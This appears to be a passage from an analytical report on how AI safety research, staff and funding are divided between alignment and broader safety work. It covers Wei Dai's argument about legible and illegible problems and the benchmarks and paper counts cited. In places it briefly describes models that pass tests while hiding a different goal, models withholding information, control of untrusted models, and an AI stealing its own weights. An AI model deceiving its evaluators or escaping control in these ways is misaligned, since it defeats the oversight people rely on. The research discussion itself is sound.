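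A short head start can still matter. Suppose a company would build a testing tool in 18 months, and a grant makes one available in six. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, models would become able to do tasks about ten times as long during the extra year that the tool was available. If the company would have built it in seven months, the grant would make it available only a month earlier, which would help very little. AISI's Challenge Fund, which covers a range of AI security problems, asks applicants for research that wouldn't otherwise happen. That's the right test, though applicants have an incentive to claim that their research meets it.

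Pragmatic AI Safety, which supports a broad portfolio, defended projects that reduce extinction risk only indirectly, but warned that the less direct the path, the more easily research can drift from its purpose. People who never cared about existential risk may take a project in a direction that suits them, and those who did care may keep pursuing a proxy, such as a benchmark score, after it has stopped being relevant. It therefore called for researchers and grantmakers motivated by existential risk to keep checking that the work was still relevant. A safety budget spread over many indirect projects needs more of this checking than a concentrated one, and the checking takes time that the people able to do it could spend on research.

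Christiano saw the same danger in training models with human feedback, a method he had helped create. He didn't think that improving the method automatically counted as alignment research, and he wanted each project to explain which important failure it addressed. He favored studying cases where a model seems to have information it isn't giving people, and deliberately reproducing, on a small scale, failures that might eventually be fatal. By that standard, a project to make a chatbot more polite would need much more justification than one to find out whether it was withholding information, even if a company would pay for both.

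## Can broad safety work divert attention or give false reassurance?

Safety money that pays for something a company would have done anyway is wasted. Some critics of broad portfolios make a more serious complaint, that such work dilutes AI safety. This can mean three different things:

- **Diversion.** Researchers and money that would have gone to goal misalignment go elsewhere.
- **A weaker word.** "Safety" comes to mean easier things, so people can claim to support it without touching the hard problems.
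- **False reassurance.** Researchers solve the problems everyone can see, and the system looks fit to release although hidden problems remain.

Diverting attention and giving false reassurance can happen separately. A broad programme might recruit only newcomers, so that alignment research loses nobody, and still persuade a government that AI is safer than it is.

### Problems that leaders can see

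*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in detail that some safety work does harm. Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow a system's release until the problem looks solved. For most companies, examples include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction or one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. A problem is "illegible" if leaders are likely to overlook it because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

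If leaders delay release until the legible problems are solved, solving one brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and may do harm in the same way as work that makes AI more capable. Dai had the idea after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, and felt bad about the news despite having often called for more philosophers in the field.

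Here is an example with invented numbers. A future AI system has one visible problem and one hidden problem, and a funder can pay for an extra team:

- The visible problem will take six years to solve, or four with the extra team. If it remains at release, it brings a 20% chance of catastrophe.
- Researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving the hidden problem, or 20% with the extra team. If it remains at release, it brings a separate 50% chance of catastrophe.

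The total risk depends on whether leaders wait for a solution to the visible problem:

| What the extra team does | Risk if leaders wait | Risk if leaders release in year four regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.6% | 46.2% |
| Works on the visible problem | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Works on the hidden problem | 13.1% | 36.4% |

If leaders wait, work on the visible problem raises the risk, because it removes two years in which someone might have solved the hidden one. The chance that the hidden problem is still unsolved is 53% (0.9⁶) after six years and 66% (0.9⁴) after four. If leaders won't wait, the same work is the best use of the team.

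A funder who is unsure what leaders will do should choose the hidden problem if there's more than about a 15% chance that leaders will wait. But work on the visible problem is worse than nothing only if that chance is above about 68%. Dai's advice about what to work on is therefore easier to defend than the claim that work on the visible problem does harm. The advice depends on the hidden problem being tractable. If the extra team could raise the yearly chance of solving it only from 10% to 12%, the 15% threshold would rise to 54%.

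### Would leaders wait?

Several people who replied to Dai doubted that they would. One pointed out that alignment problems are obviously still unsolved and that nobody in charge is halting development. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to push companies to release a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

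As a third commenter noted, current releases aren't that dangerous, so the Grok episode is weak evidence of what leaders would do with a much more dangerous system. But it does show that a visible fault won't necessarily stop a customer from going ahead, let alone a developer.

Dai answered that the argument still works if we replace "legible problems" with problems that are likely to delay a release. That's true, but the argument then covers far fewer problems. One commenter applied this to Carlsmith, whose work was expected to involve Anthropic's model spec, a description of how its models should behave. Anthropic would hardly postpone a model because the spec was mediocre. The commenter argued that without Carlsmith, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

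The same commenter thought the best time to work on a problem is often when it's most visible, because researchers can then reproduce it and test solutions. Dai's comparison assumed that the two kinds of problem were equally tractable, which they often aren't. Failed work on a visible problem can also delay a release. Another reply gave the example of jailbreak research, which supports caution if attacks keep succeeding and defences keep failing.

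Work on some visible problems may be a step towards addressing hidden ones. Dai reads Christiano's defence of human feedback this way, but asks whether some even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to aim for.

Much of the disagreement is about whether hidden problems will become visible on their own. One commenter suggested that researchers who study current models expect AI's failures to become obvious as it grows more capable, so it makes sense to have solutions ready by then. Dai is more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems. Britain's prime minister quoted warnings about loss of control to Parliament in November 2026, which gives the first view some support but isn't evidence that politicians will notice the philosophical problems in time.

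### False confidence and hidden side effects

Dai's argument is mainly about lost time, but false confidence could do harm even if the release date stayed the same. For example, a hospital that believed its AI system was safe might stop checking the system's decisions. One commenter compared civilisation to a vehicle heading for a disaster, and argued that solving visible problems can make people think they can steer when they can't, so they become comfortable going faster. The commenter thought it most important that people understand how well they can steer, and would rather they underestimated this than overestimated it.

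This worry seems more robust than Dai's because it doesn't depend on leaders holding a system back until researchers have solved a problem. It's also easier to address, because researchers who fix one fault can say which faults they haven't looked for.

A comment that another participant credits to John Wentworth raises a different concern. The commenter wasn't very worried about unfounded confidence, and distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. The commenter objected that fixes for visible problems often make hidden ones worse, and the main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Wentworth had already criticised in 2022. If that's the main danger, researchers can still work on visible problems but should choose better methods.

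Dai thinks the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible, and that succeeding at this would be almost as good as solving them. In the example above, if leaders understood both problems and waited until both were solved, neither would remain at release. But the wait could be long, since at a 10% chance per year the hidden problem would take ten years to solve on average. If leaders would release in year four regardless, telling them about the problem would help only if it also brought in more researchers. This advice therefore depends even more on leaders' willingness to wait than the rest of Dai's argument does.

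A funder would also have trouble choosing whom to pay, because when nobody else understands a problem, it's hard to tell whether the person working on it has found something important or is wasting time. One commenter worried that visible problems might generally be more important, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to unproductive reflection.

Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, expecting readers to dismiss them, but published a list a few days later in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes the possibilities that power granted by AI will corrupt people's values, that AI systems will manipulate people, perhaps unintentionally, and that a developer who takes safety seriously will struggle to win a race. Dai doubted that anyone could explain all of them to the relevant people. It might be simpler to persuade leaders that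 there are probably important problems they can't see. They would then have less reason to go ahead just because the known problems had been solved.

### Hidden problems on both sides

Dai's distinction doesn't match the division between a concentrated focus and a broad portfolio. Both kinds of problem occur inside and outside alignment:

| | Leaders probably see it | Leaders may overlook it |
|---|---|---|
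| **Goal misalignment** | A chatbot says it wants people to die out | A model behaves well in every test but has learned a different goal |
| **Other problems** | A model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon | AI systems coordinate so well that power gradually concentrates in a few organisations |

A reply under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* describes alignment work at AI companies as legible "almost by definition". A funder who accepted Dai's argument might therefore avoid such work and pay for research on concentration of power, which is part of a broad portfolio.

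Dai also criticised MIRI for concentrating too much on AI takeover caused by misalignment. A breakthrough in alignment would remove MIRI's main argument for holding back. The public would then see no reason to wait, although other serious problems remained, so a concentrated focus could give false reassurance if it succeeded.

How visible a problem is also depends on the person. Commenters disagreed about whether gradual disempowerment was an illegible problem. One said that some people find the problem obvious, while others think solving alignment would make it go away.

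### What counts as safety work

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. The researchers compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined score for general ability. Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability or the computing used in training, so a company could raise its "safety" score just by training a larger model.

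Broad safety work can divert attention because popular benchmarks influence where researchers and funders put their effort. Ren and colleagues add that companies under public pressure have a reason to report flattering scores, and that researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety when they apply for grants.

The results count against blaming the problem on breadth, because "alignment" was one of the easier labels to misuse, judged by correlation with general ability. MT-Bench, a standard alignment benchmark, had a 79% correlation with general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which belongs to robustness, had a negative correlation on all three benchmarks tested, so more capable models tended to do slightly worse.

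However, MT-Bench mainly measures whether people would like a model's answers, which reveals very little about whether the model has a hidden goal. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the individual figures may have changed. The study shows that mislabelling is possible, but does not measure how many researchers or how much money mislabelling has diverted.

The label can also put people off, as Christiano feared when companies made their chatbots too cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that arguments about AI ethics made the word "safety" so unpopular with the US administration and many in Congress that it became hard to get them to listen to concerns about existential risk. This is one commentator's impression, but it's a reason for people working on extinction risks to explain them without relying on the word.

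### Is attention a fixed quantity?

The best-known argument about distraction is made against work on existential risk. Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

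The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

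Mowshowitz called the experiment's findings "rather definitive". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Hoes's reading is better because the experiment measured people's reactions to a few headlines.

The study provides little evidence about whether broad safety work takes resources from alignment. It tested whether concern about extinction reduces concern about immediate harms, whereas the complaint about dilution is that work on other problems reduces effort on misaligned goals. A commenter under Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that this complaint could be true even if concern about extinction doesn't reduce concern about immediate harms. The same experiments could help to test whether public concern about immediate harms reduces concern about extinction, because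 one group read only about immediate harms and Hoes and Gilardi published their data.

Public concern also differs from a research budget. People can become more worried about bias and extinction at the same time, but a researcher who spends time on one has less for the other. Mowshowitz accepts that limited resources force people to choose. Over several years those resources can grow, and work on one AI problem might bring more money to the whole field.

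Arvind Narayanan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used to believe that existential risk was a distraction but has said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks the groups campaigning on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other since the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose organisations include campaign and communications groups, report that public concern about AI rises when messages stress immediate harms such as job losses and mental health problems. They say that messages about extinction haven't led to sustained public action. A broad campaign might therefore reach more people. But a voter worried about losing a job may ask for retraining or unemployment benefits, neither of which funds research on AI systems' goals.

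A long list of worries can also weaken an argument. According to Mowshowitz, critics who hear five reasons for concern often attack the one they find weakest and ignore the other four.

### Have people left alignment for other safety work?

To test whether broad safety programmes divert researchers from alignment, someone would have to record what individual researchers worked on before and after a programme opened, and compare them with similar researchers who had no such opportunity. They would also need to know where the programme's recruits came from, because a cyberdefence specialist hired from a bank probably wouldn't have worked on alignment anyway. Grant records could show whether funders that took up new areas cut their alignment grants or increased their total spending.

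Figures for how the field divides its effort can't show on their own whether broad safety work diverts attention from alignment. Suppose alignment has 100 of the field's 200 researchers, and five years later it has 150 out of 500. Its share has fallen from 50% to 30%, although it has gained 50 people. Some diversion may still have happened, because the totals would be the same if 20 alignment researchers had left for monitoring and 70 newcomers had joined.

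Nobody seems to have published a study that follows researchers in this way, so claims about diversion rest mostly on anecdotes. In one anecdote, from the discussion of Dai's essay, the shift was away from broad safety work. A reader who had spent time the previous month thinking about protection against AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats reported caring slightly less about it after reading Dai's argument.

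## How do laboratories, institutes and funders divide their effort?

Companies, institutes and funders have published their plans, which list many kinds of danger. Several people have also counted papers, staff and grants, but these counts are harder to interpret because the results often depend on what people call alignment. Nobody has tracked individual researchers as they move between areas.

### What the companies plan

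Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recommends a "portfolio approach", but not the kind that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Anthropic didn't know how difficult it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for three scenarios:

| Scenario | How hard the problem is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as human feedback, are already largely sufficient | Reduce present-day harms, and perhaps switch to helping policymakers |
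| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and urge the world not to build such systems |

A funder could follow this plan by giving all ten research posts to alignment. Some researchers would improve current training methods, some would study models' inner workings in case those methods failed, and some would look for evidence that nothing works. This split allows for uncertainty about how hard alignment is, but to prepare for catastrophes that have nothing to do with a model's goals, the funder would also have to pay for something like cyberdefence.

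If alignment is easy, most of the remaining danger comes from misuse, automation and shifts in international power, so anyone who thinks it might be easy has a reason to fund work on those problems too. In 2023 Anthropic mostly left such work for later. Five of its six research areas were about training models well or checking whether the training had worked, and the sixth was about AI's effects on society.

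Switching focus later requires knowing which scenario is real, and Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. A model that passes every test may be safe or may only be pretending to be. Anthropic made a "big, risky bet" that interpretability would eventually let researchers distinguish the two. In mid-2026, the essay setting out these views was still on Anthropic's website with its original date and no marked revisions.

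Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, starts from four kinds of failure: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They concentrate on the first two and leave out mistakes, which they consider much less likely to cause severe harm. Structural risks are harms that arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented. Shah and colleagues leave these out too, because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

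That is a reason for Google DeepMind not to do the work, but it is not evidence of how dangerous structural risks are. A government that copied the company's priorities would neglect the problems the company had left to others.

The plan also favours methods that developers can quickly add to current training, because Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and doubt that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready by then. They defer work on drifting goals and on new risks from superintelligence. So although misalignment is one of its two main subjects, the plan largely leaves out the version that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

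OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists three kinds of failure: human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. OpenAI says its rule is to reduce each risk according to its impact and how much the company can affect it today, which is close to weighing marginal returns. The document gives no figures for how OpenAI applies this rule in practice.

OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and that it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, partly as practice for that moment. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. A sharp left turn of the kind Soares describes would make those lessons fail. OpenAI's strategy therefore depends on the prediction that no such turn will happen, which supporters of a concentrated focus often reject.

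### What the UK institute covers

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, is closer to a broad portfolio. It lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, science that could be misused, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, society's resilience, and AI's influence on people. Only the work on autonomous systems is mainly about AI escaping human control. The institute chooses areas partly by whether the harm would be severe or threaten national security, and favours solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver.

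Its research on solutions consists of work on safeguards against misuse, control of models that may be misaligned, and alignment. The alignment researchers began with honesty, since a system that hides information could also sabotage research on making it safe. They are looking for proofs that a training process would produce an honest system if it ran to completion, and for experimental evidence that real training gets close enough.

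The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but not how it divides them. Its team names don't show the division either. In October 2026 it was recruiting for a Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, which covers both people who misuse AI and AI that acts on its own.

### One failure, several labels

The organisations also define misalignment differently. Google DeepMind counts only harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. OpenAI counts any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. OpenAI could therefore count the overloaded power line, which Google DeepMind classes as a mistake, as misalignment.

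The AI Security Institute defines alignment broadly for its £27 million grant fund, the Alignment Project. The definition includes research on following human intent, avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight and control. Totals of "alignment" funding that count this fund will therefore include some work that would be useful only if alignment failed.

### Counting papers

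In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, giving each paper the one category that fitted it best. They found the papers by searching the companies' websites and a large archive of research papers. They included research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, which they describe as broader than alignment, but left out systemic safety.

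Conference papers provide a larger and more recent sample. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not including NeurIPS 2026. A language model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety research based on their titles and abstracts. That research rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The two counts use different categories, but it is possible to group them roughly:

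| Area | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, including human feedback, honesty and deception | 38 (48%) | 687 (30%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Attacks, robustness and safeguards | 12 (15%) | 783 (34%) |
| Everything else | 11 (14%) | 201 (9%) |

If a funder filled ten posts in the same proportions as the company papers, five would go to goals, two to interpretability, two to attacks and defences, and one to everything else. In the proportions of the conference papers, three would go to goals, three to interpretability, three to attacks and defences, and one to everything else. If interpretability counts as monitoring, the conference split closely resembles that of the imaginary funder with a broad portfolio, who gave alignment three posts out of ten.

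But much interpretability research is meant to find out whether a model has hidden goals, so it could just as well count as alignment. Counting it that way would raise alignment's share to 71% of the company papers and 58% of the conference papers. How interpretability is classified matters more than most of the differences between the two samples.

Soares would probably accept neither total. A field can devote half its papers to alignment and still do little of the work that supporters of a concentrated focus want. Of the 38 company papers on goals, 31 are about improving human feedback (the method Wentworth criticised), including by using AI to help with the judging. Agent foundations, the theoretical field closest to MIRI's old work, accounts for 27 of the conference papers, or about 1%.

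#### What the paper counts miss

Companies don't publish all their research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some research on robustness is safer to keep secret because it could help attackers, so the true share of robustness work may be higher than its share of published papers. They found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems, but less than a year later Google DeepMind made control one of its two lines of defence against misalignment. Either the company's interests changed quickly or some of the work had already been going on unpublished.

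Delaney and colleagues also asked which research companies have reasons to do anyway. Human feedback makes chatbots less likely to offend customers, for example, so companies will pay for it. They expected three areas to stay small without outside money:

- small, deliberately misaligned models for testing safety methods
- risks from interactions between AI systems
- new designs that are safe from the start

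At least one of these is directly about misaligned goals, and another belongs to the broad portfolio. A funder who favors either approach could use the list to avoid paying for work that companies will do themselves.

Conference papers underrepresent work on policy, biology and computer security because specialists in those fields mostly publish elsewhere. It's therefore unsurprising that only 26 of the papers were about policy and three about biological risk. The small share for "everything else" is weak evidence that people neglect those problems.

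Most of the growth in safety papers has come from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to such an organisation or its funders. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Other researchers may choose topics because they are interesting, publishable or useful to an employer, so nobody has chosen the overall mix by weighing which risks matter most.

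Even safety's share of all AI research is uncertain. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%. That is twice safety's share of conference papers in 2025. However, the paper covers only five companies and six American universities, and its count includes reliability research that a stricter count would leave out.

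### Counting people

By one estimate, about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 100. If the estimate is right, non-technical work grew from a quarter of the field to nearly half in three years, a large move towards a broad portfolio.

The details are much less reliable. The estimate assigns each organisation a single speciality, so it counts all 40 people listed at Anthropic as interpretability researchers. It lists ten people at one university centre, but a member of that centre said the number was about 18. At another centre, a member thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on the relevant problems. The estimate lists 50 technical staff at the AI Security Institute, half the number the institute reports.

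Better record-keeping wouldn't fully show how laboratories divide their effort. According to OpenAI's *Hello World*, the post that introduced its alignment blog, the company has dedicated alignment and safety teams, but many other teams share the work. A list of safety researchers would miss an engineer who spends one day a week making a model more honest, and it might include someone on a safety team who spends most of the week getting a product ready for release.

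### Following the money

Philanthropic money has grown even faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

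Other donors are much smaller. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025 and that Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026. The largest donor's opinion about alignment can therefore change how philanthropic funding as a whole is divided.

Resolution, a research group formerly called Sequent, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving for alignment research, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The full grant equals nearly half of what Coefficient Giving committed to its whole AI safety portfolio in 2025. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the group will either make progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in, or find evidence of why alignment is hard. Like Anthropic's 2023 plan, this hedges against uncertainty about how hard one problem,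 alignment, will be.

Governments spend more on securing the systems around AI than on aligning AI itself. Britain's October 2026 plan gives £70 million to a centre for finding software vulnerabilities and £60 million to a National Cyber Shield, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Together, these sums are almost five times the Alignment Project's funding. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that philanthropists give about $1 to AI safety and security research for every $400 spent on making AI more capable, and that almost none of that $1 goes to work on AI and cybersecurity.

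Cyberdefence looks neglected if you count only philanthropy, but well funded once you include government budgets. A private donor should look at both, since public money may already cover the next most useful project. The donor also has to check what the public money buys, because a national cyber programme may do little to stop an AI system from stealing its own weights from a company's computers.

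Grants are a poor guide to research in other areas too. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, but about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. The most likely explanation is that companies pay for much of the research themselves. In governance, funding came before publications. The same analysis found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, although Coefficient Giving's recent growth may have changed that.

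Many funders' categories are too broad to show where the money went. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* examined 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for grants and found that 86% of the money was for AI, a category that could include both alignment theory and political campaigns. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out questions for technical researchers but also welcomes proposals that fit none of them exactly, if they serve the same scientific aims. Applicants to such a call partly decide what the funder supports.

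### What experts would fund

The conference papers don't match experts' priorities. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, experts ranked monitoring agents and evaluating deception near the top, and robustness to small changes in the input near the bottom. The conferences accepted 34 papers on scheming and deception and 53 on monitoring, but 298 on adversarial robustness.

This suggests that research has lagged behind what specialists consider most useful. It isn't strong evidence, since only 53 people took part in the survey and very few rated each area. The conference count also goes back to 2019, and adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. The gap may already be narrowing, since interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023 and papers on deception and monitoring began to appear after being almost absent.

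Larger groups of experts have agreed on lists of priorities, but not on how to weight them. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has four main chapters, on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience. The 2025 edition had three main areas and no separate one for resilience. The added chapter broadens the agenda, but a government could follow it and spend either 2% or 40% of its budget on resilience.

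### Broad, concentrated or neither?

The field as a whole looks more like a broad portfolio than a concentrated one. It produces many papers on goals, interpretability and defences, about half its known staff do non-technical work, and governments are putting large sums into cybersecurity and biology. But nobody designed this portfolio, and it has gaps. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on the safety of interacting AI systems, even though companies now sell agents that work together.

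Some parts of the field are concentrated. Human feedback and interpretability made up nearly two thirds of the company papers, and the Resolution grant commits a very large sum to alignment. A funder with a concentrated focus could reasonably complain that human feedback research mostly improves products, and one with a broad portfolio could complain that most of the rest of the work is in areas where companies or governments already have an interest.

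None of the three companies has published how it divides its safety staff or computing power among misuse, misalignment and other risks, and these are the most important missing figures. Computing power may matter most, because a team of ten that can run experiments on the company's best model can achieve far more than a team of the same size that has to wait for spare machines.
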